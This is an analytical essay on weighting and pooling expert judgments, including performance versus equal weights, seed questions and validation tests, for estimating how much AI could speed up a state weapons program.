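Cooke and colleagues describe how the weights varied in a 2018 panel on melting ice sheets, which had 20 experts and 16 seeds. There are 560 ways to choose 13 of the seeds to set the weights. Eight experts received some weight under at least one of these choices. For seven of them, the weight ranged from zero to one, so an expert could have no influence or total control depending on which three seeds the analyst left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests validate the method and not the weights of a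 specific panel. This instability may help explain why, in Calleo's simulations, non-optimized weights beat equal weights while optimized ones gained little.

### Averaging percentiles and judging by point forecasts

The method of averaging experts' judgments can matter as much as the weights. All the comparisons so far average the experts' distributions, but many analysts average the percentiles because it is quicker. Suppose one panelist's 90 percent range for AI uplift is 1 to 5 percent and another's is 30 to 50 percent. Averaging the percentiles produces a range of 15.5 to 27.5 percent, which both panelists consider very unlikely to contain the answer. Averaging the distributions preserves the disagreement by keeping about half the probability near each panelist's range.

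Averaging experts' percentiles instead of their distributions makes panels look more certain than they should be. Colson and Cooke report that distributions made by averaging percentiles had calibration scores below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 panels and below 0.001 in nine. In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues found a median calibration score of 0.10 for averaged percentiles and 0.36 for equally weighted distributions. The 90 percent ranges contained 77 percent of the true values with averaged percentiles and 85 percent with the other methods. An agency that chooses equal weights should therefore average distributions, as SaferAI's procedure in effect does.

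Cooke and colleagues also compared methods for producing a single best estimate. Simply averaging the experts' medians gave errors that were typically 1.58 times as large as those from the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.29 times as large as those from the median of the equally weighted distribution. A good part of the improvement therefore came from averaging the experts' distributions instead of their medians. The equally weighted distribution's errors were about 1.2 times as large as the performance-weighted distribution's.

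Cooke and colleagues don't describe holding back any seeds for this comparison, so it probably makes performance weighting look better than it is. Eggstaff's team did hold seeds back, and Colson and Cooke report that the true value was closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equal-weighted one in 74 percent of 75 million predictions. The team reused the same seeds in many different splits, so the number of predictions is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. The direction of the result is still notable, because the classical model doesn't reward accurate medians. In the reef study, some groups' best estimates under optimized weights were less accurate than those of the middle-ranked individual.

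An agency could also let the panel agree on an answer. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts first give their own judgments, then discuss them and agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer of the discussion would hold. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* tested this on a panel for a clinical trial of a test for motor neuron disease. Under proper scoring rules, which the study used instead of Cooke's product, SHELF did better than both performance and equal weighting, and all three did better than the individual experts. The study covered only one panel, and Cooke rejects such rules as a basis for weights, but the result shows that the best method can depend on the measure and on which methods are compared.

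### Targets that somebody later observed

The Dutch office-rent study is a rare case in which the targets became known. Its 16 seeds were published rent indices for prime offices in large cities, and its targets were the rents of buildings that an investment firm managed. Cooke and Goossens report that, a year later, the analysts compared 15 of those rents with the predictions. On the seeds alone, the calibration score was 0.33 with performance weights and 0.056 with equal weights. On the seeds and targets together, the scores were 0.82 and 0.005, respectively.

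The equally weighted distribution must have fit the targets poorly, because a good fit wouldn't have lowered its score so much. The rise in the performance-weighted score is harder to interpret. If true values tended to fall below the performance-weighted medians on the seeds and above them on the targets, the errors would partly cancel, and the combined score would be better than the score on either set alone. Cooke and Goossens don't give a score for the targets alone. The case favors performance weighting, but its seeds and targets were both Dutch rents, whereas the budget of an old weapons program has much less in common with the effect of AI on a future one.

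In another of their panels, the targets also served as seeds. Nine experts in options trading predicted the next morning's opening level of the Amsterdam stock exchange on 38 occasions. Performance weighting and equal weighting both had a calibration score of 0.95, but performance weighting had more than twice the information score. Yet the experts predicted the opening level no better than a simple forecast based on historical averages. The panel was therefore not worth consulting even though performance weighting beat equal weighting, and the analysts could discover this only because they learned the true value every morning.

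## How to choose weights when the uplift will never be observed

An agency that asks experts about AI uplift will never learn the true value, so it has to choose weights by inferring how well the experts judge uplift from how well they answer other kinds of questions. The options traders learned the true value every morning, and the Dutch rent analysts learned theirs after a year.

### What performance weights assume

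The inference is that experts who did better on the seeds will also do better on AI uplift. Suppose a panel has n experts, expert i has weight wᵢ, and eᵢ is the error that expert would make on the target question if anyone could measure it. Compared with equal weighting, performance weighting changes the panel's average error by

Σ (wᵢ − 1/n) × eᵢ

A negative sum means an improvement, and it occurs only if experts with more than equal weight tend to have smaller errors on the target. The weights come from questions about old programs and the errors concern AI, so the weights and errors could be unrelated. Experts in Uncertainty's *Introducing structured expert judgement* cautions that expertise in one domain doesn't imply expertise in related areas or skill at judging uncertainty.

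Even if experts who score better on the calibration questions do estimate uplift more accurately, the relationship may be too weak to justify concentrating the weights. Pooling works partly because the experts' errors cancel, and they cancel less when one expert has most of the weight. Suppose five experts' best estimates of the uplift have independent errors that average zero, and one expert gets 90 percent of the weight and another gets 10 percent. The mean of the pooled distribution is then more accurate than under equal weights only if the leading expert's typical error is less than about 44 percent of the others'. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, that threshold rises to about 76 percent.

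### The case for weighting and the case against

Equal weighting also assumes that differences in seed scores don't help predict how well experts will judge the target. That is hard to believe when the retired manager missed nine of twenty true values and the inspector missed two. Zheng and Zhang found that averaging AI models' answers equally worked well when every model was strong but became fragile when the pool included unreliable ones. Seed questions let them identify the unreliable models.

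Colson and Cooke also quote a National Academy of Sciences report on the social cost of carbon, which states that performance-weighted averages usually outperform simple ones. This supports performance weighting in general, but it does not show that an expert's skill in one subject carries over to another.

Zheng and Zhang's results also give the main argument against weighting. A single weight per model did well when quality was stable across subjects. When a model was good at one subject and bad at another, they needed a separate weight for each subject, which they could set because they had seed questions in every subject. A weapons panel has seed questions about history and few or none about AI. If its best historian knows AI models only casually, performance weighting could give that person most of the influence over a question about AI.

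Estimated weights are also noisy. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, cite a proof that an equally weighted average varies less than one whose weights come from fitting past data by least squares. They describe a compromise that has worked well in practice, which is to take a simple average of the best-performing group and ignore everyone else.

The agency can depart from equal weights without being sure that skill carries over, but the less sure it is, the smaller the departure should be. Suppose that the leading expert's errors on AI are a third the size of the other four experts' if skill carries over, and that all five are equally accurate if it doesn't. With independent errors, the leader's best weight is 69 percent if skill is certain to carry over, 31 percent if the chance is one in two, and 23 percent if the chance is one in five. Shared errors would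 justify somewhat more weight, but an analyst who is unsure whether skill carries over should still stay much closer to the equal weight of 20 percent than to 90 percent.

### Tests that are still possible

Some checks need no true values. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes one that SaferAI ran on its nine human experts. For each expert, the team calculated the correlation between how wide the expert's ranges were and how far their best guesses were from the group's average. The team reasoned that an expert who has the same information as their colleagues but disagrees with most of them should be less certain. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38.

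This measure would be a poor basis for weights. An expert who is confidently right when the others are wrong gets a low correlation, and the SaferAI team points out that all the experts might be far from the true value. The measure is more useful for finding answers to check with the experts. The team also noticed that one expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and that another expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

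Three further tests compare experts with known facts. The table applies them to the grid of 18 seeds from six sources.

| Test | What sets the weights | What tests them | What success would show | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random held-out seeds | 14 history seeds | The other 4 | Score differences reflect more than luck on single questions | 3,060 overlapping splits of the same answers |
| Leaving out a program | 15 seeds from five sources | 3 seeds from the sixth | Skill carries over to an unfamiliar program | Six splits |
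| History to trial | All 18 history seeds | Results of unpublished uplift trials | Skill carries over from history to the effects of AI | Perhaps two trials a year |

Random splits are the weakest test because they leave related seeds on both sides. When an analyst holds out four of the 18 seeds at random, each has a 98 percent chance of sharing a program with at least one seed used to set the weights. An expert who happened to guess that Iraq's program was large gains weight from one Iraqi seed and then does well on a held-out one. Calleo objects to published cross-validation in general on the same grounds, arguing that random splits favor experts who were right about the particular facts tested, whether or not they are well calibrated. Keeping related seeds together avoids the problem.

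Leaving out one program at a time does that, but provides only six results. If performance weighting and equal weighting were equally good, performance weighting would win all six about 1.6 percent of the time and at least five about 11 percent of the time, so only winning all six would be convincing. Even these percentages are calculated as if the six results were independent, although any two of them share most of the seeds that set their weights. The test is also biased against performance weighting, as Clemen's was, so a loss would be weaker evidence than a win.

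The analyst can also use the grid to repeat this test, leaving out one kind of quantity at a time. For example, they can leave out all three durations and check whether weights based on staff, spending and sites still work on them. Success on the durations would be the most relevant result because the target question is about time saved.

Only the test on unpublished trials includes AI. The experts answer seed questions about past weapons programs and also forecast the results of an unpublished trial. The analyst sets the weights from the seed answers alone and, once the trial's results are released, checks whether those weights produced a better forecast than equal weights. Such a test would already exist if the 77 people who forecast the Active Site trial for Parry and colleagues had also answered seed questions about weapons programs.

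It would still have been a single trial. A dozen experts' forecasts of the same trial are not a dozen independent observations, because one surprising result makes everybody who expected little from AI look good at once. Even if the analyst treated them as independent, and the true correlation between the experts' history scores and their accuracy on the trial were 0.3, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level would detect it only about one time in four. Counting wins would also take several trials, because performance weighting would have to win five out of five before luck became an unlikely explanation. With even odds on each trial, that would happen by chance 3 percent of the time.

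Existing forecasting projects can't fill the gap yet. Jackson and colleagues mention ForecastBench, which compares forecasts by people and AI systems, but say it hasn't covered the technical questions most relevant to AI risk. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), funded by Los Alamos National Laboratory, encourages researchers to share the findings of future uplift studies. The agency would want those findings shared only after its panel had recorded its forecasts.

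Five wins would make it more plausible that the weights help on the target, but the agency would still be extrapolating from short trials to a state program.

### Five experts and one threshold

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that AI would shorten the program by more than 30 percent, and their answers are 5, 10, 10, 20 and 60 percent. The table shows the pooled chance under several sets of weights, first with all five experts and then without the expert who gave the lowest or highest estimate, with the others' weights scaled up in proportion. The halfway rows average each expert's weight with an equal share of 20 percent.

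| Weights | All five experts | Without the expert at 60% | Without the expert at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 21% | 11% | 25% |
| 90% on the expert at 60%, 10% on the expert at 5% | 54.5% | 5% | 60% |
| Halfway between that and equal | 38% | 11% | 44% |
| 90% on the expert at 5%, 10% on the expert at 60% | 10.5% | 5% | 60% |
| Halfway between that and equal | 16% | 8% | 29% |

The concentrated weights give answers that differ by a factor of five, and the seed questions alone determine which one the agency sees. If skill on the historical questions doesn't carry over to AI uplift, the choice between 10.5 and 54.5 percent is nearly random. Equal weighting doesn't solve this, because one expert accounts for 12 of its 21 percentage points. In SaferAI's human panel, a few very high estimates likewise pulled the mean total risk above the middle half of the results.

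The choice of weights affects some decisions and not others. An agency that tightens its controls when the chance exceeds 5 percent would do so under every set of weights in the column for all five experts, and one that waits for 60 percent would do so under none of them. With a threshold of 15 percent, the agency would act under every set except the one that gives 90 percent of the weight to the expert whose estimate is 5 percent.

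The agency can also work backward to find how much weight the expert at 60 percent would need to push the pooled chance past 15 percent. If the other four experts share the remaining weight equally, that expert would need about 8 percent. Officials may find it easier to judge whether the expert deserves at least that much weight than to defend an exact figure. They can base this judgment on the expert's reasons and knowledge of AI, which the seed scores don't measure.

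### A procedure the agency can fix in advance

Because the weights can decide the outcome, the analyst should write down the weighting rule before anyone sees the target answers. It should list the seeds and their true values, the assumed dependence between them, the cut-off, the round of answers that counts, and the threshold for action. Otherwise the analyst could try several defensible rules and keep the one whose result they liked best. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) discourages one version of this, using calibration power to steer results, as Calleo notes. A colleague can keep the target answers sealed until the analyst has calculated the weights.

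With few independent seeds, the rule should not optimize the cut-off. In Calleo's simulations, optimized weights gained little over equal ones, and non-optimized weights spread influence over the equivalent of about three or four of the eight experts. Non-optimized weights have a weaker record than optimized ones on the seeds used to set them. Colson and Cooke found that equal weighting was better calibrated than non-optimized weighting in 30 percent of their 33 panels. But that comparison is little evidence of performance on new questions, because optimization aims for a good score on those same seeds.

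The rule can also move the weights partway toward equality. *Shrinking the Variance in Experts’ “Classical” Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation* develops a statistical version. It calculates weights from the first ten seeds of panels that had more than ten, and uses the remaining seeds to estimate how much each expert's weight varies. A weapons panel won't have spare seeds for that, so its analyst would have to decide by judgment how far to move the weights. Moving them at least halfway seems reasonable until a trial has tested whether skill on the seeds transfers to uplift questions. With the five experts above, moving them halfway keeps the pooled chance over 15 percent whichever extreme expert did well on the seeds.

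Halfway weights give every member of a five-person panel at least a tenth of the influence, even one who is very poorly calibrated. An agency that won't accept this can use the seed questions only to exclude experts and weight the rest equally, much like the compromise Huang and colleagues describe. This treats experts who scored 0.83 and 0.39 alike, consistent with Hanea and Nane's advice that such differences mean little. The result can still depend heavily on which experts are excluded. Excluding the one who estimated 60 percent, for example, lowers the pooled chance from 21 to 11 percent.

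After opening the answers, the analyst should report the equally weighted distribution, the performance-weighted one, and each expert's own. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), which estimates how well security controls work, similarly plots the beliefs of eight experts beside two pools, one weighted equally and one weighted by the experts' ratings of their own expertise. Its model then uses the lowest of four central values as a cautious estimate of a control's effectiveness. For AI uplift, the cautious choice would be the highest value. An agency would do better to build that caution into the threshold, where everyone can see it, than into the estimate.

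The analyst should then recalculate the result with each expert left out in turn, and recompute the weights with each program's seeds left out in turn. For a panel of five and the grid of six sources, that takes eleven calculations. If removing the Libyan seeds gives a different expert the largest weight and changes the decision, the agency's policy depends on three facts about Libya.

If every weighting leads to the same decision, the agency doesn't need to settle which is best. If they lead to different decisions, I'd default to the equally weighted result until history scores have predicted several trials, because a difference in seed scores is too weak a reason to override it. The agency should also state openly that the decision depends on the weights. It can ask the experts with the most influence on the result to explain their answers to one another, although agreement afterward isn't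 proof of accuracy. In a study by Parry and colleagues, forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after the forecasters saw the trial results and one another's answers, but nobody knows whether the new consensus is nearer the truth.

### Slanted answers to questions nobody can check

A panelist may have reasons to slant an answer about AI. A former official may want tighter export controls, a consultant may work for an AI company, and anyone who has taken a public position may want to defend it. The scoring encourages honest answers to the seed questions, but it can't do the same for the target question because the answer will never be checked against a true value.

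Performance weighting can make slanted answers more effective. An expert who answers the seed questions honestly and earns 90 percent of the weight can then say 80 percent instead of 60 on the target and raise the pooled chance by 18 percentage points. The same exaggeration adds 4 points under equal weights and 11 under the halfway weights. Item weights would also tempt experts to narrow their ranges on the target, because narrower ranges earn more weight, so global weights are safer here. It also helps if experts don't know their seed scores when they judge the target, because then they can't tell how much influence they have.

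The choice of weights also affects experts' incentive to answer the seed questions honestly. Non-optimized weights have no cut-off and, as Colson and Cooke note, don't meet the conditions of Cooke's theorem about honest answers. An analyst can meet these conditions by fixing a low cut-off in advance, such as 0.01, and weighting everyone above it by score. Moving those weights halfway toward equality halves what an expert can gain but doesn't change which answers serve the expert best.

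The best protection against exaggeration on the target question is to ask related questions whose answers can be checked later. If the experts forecast the next uplift trial in the same session, someone who wants to exaggerate AI uplift must either exaggerate the trial forecast too, and risk a visible error within months, or give a modest forecast beside an enormous estimate for a state program, and risk being asked why by the facilitator. There may be a good answer, since trained teams could gain much more than novices, but the expert has to put it in writing for the rest of the panel to examine. Declarations of financial interests and public positions would also help readers judge the answer.

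### Ranges of probability in place of one number

Since the weights are uncertain, the agency could report the range of pooled chances that reasonable weights allow. If none of the five experts gets more than 40 percent of the weight, the pooled chance lies between 8 and 34 percent. The 40 percent limit is a judgment, but it is easier to explain than five exact weights. The range reflects only disagreement among the panelists, so it would not widen if all five were ignorant of the same thing.

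*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to report ignorance directly. In its example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and as many as four could. Lohn calls the lower figure, one in six, the Belief in a star, and the upper one, four in six, its Plausibility. The gap between them is due to ignorance. A single estimate of one in three, the share of stars among the sides you have seen, would not show that gap.

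He suggests that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These two answers and the remainder, which counts as ignorance, form a triplet. For the die, the triplet is 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Dividing the evidence for the event by the total evidence for and against it gives the probability of one in three.

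The extra questions could show why the experts at 5 and 60 percent disagree. Suppose the expert at 60 percent gives a triplet of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90, and the expert at 5 percent gives 0.04, 0.76 and 0.20. Both see little evidence that AI would save more than 30 percent of the time, but only the second sees strong evidence against it, perhaps because they think construction and procurement take up most of a program and AI can't speed them up much. The panel could then discuss that claim. Lohn shows that two groups whose probabilities of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of 250 could, at least mathematically, have the same Belief in it.

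Lohn also lets an analyst discount an expert's answer for unreliability. An expert who is sure that the chance is 20 percent has a triplet of 0.2, 0.8 and 0. If the analyst considers the expert 30 percent reliable, the triplet becomes 0.06, 0.24 and 0.7. The implied probability is still 20 percent, but 70 percent now counts as ignorance. Performance weighting instead gives any weight that one expert loses to the others, so unlike discounting every expert, it can't represent a whole panel that knows little about AI.

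Applying the same discount to the five experts and averaging the results gives a Belief of 6 percent and a Plausibility of 76 percent. This range fairly describes a panel that knows little, but it won't help an agency whose threshold is 15 percent. It also depends on a reliability figure that nobody has measured. The calibration score can't supply that figure, because a p-value isn't the probability that an expert is right, and the seed questions concern history. At 10 percent reliability, the Plausibility rises to 92 percent, so less reliable experts produce a more alarming upper figure. Lohn expects that such large numbers may motivate more aggressive policy, so an agency should never quote the Plausibility without the Belief.

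The two main rules Lohn presents for combining triplets assume that the experts' evidence is independent. If one expert is 15 percent certain of an event, another is 20 percent certain, and neither has any evidence against it, both rules give a combined Belief of 32 percent. If the two experts are former colleagues relying on the same experience, the rules count that experience twice. For experts who share evidence, Lohn recommends a different method that works more like averaging. He acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxical results, and that Belief and Plausibility don't always bound the probability when experts conflict.

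The analyst also cannot score triplets on seeds the way the classical model scores percentiles, because a true value shows where the answer fell but not how strong the evidence for it was. Lohn acknowledges that people may be less accurate with these measures than with probabilities, which analysts have practiced more. For a weapons panel, the two extra questions are therefore most useful alongside the percentiles, to record how much of each answer rests on evidence about AI.
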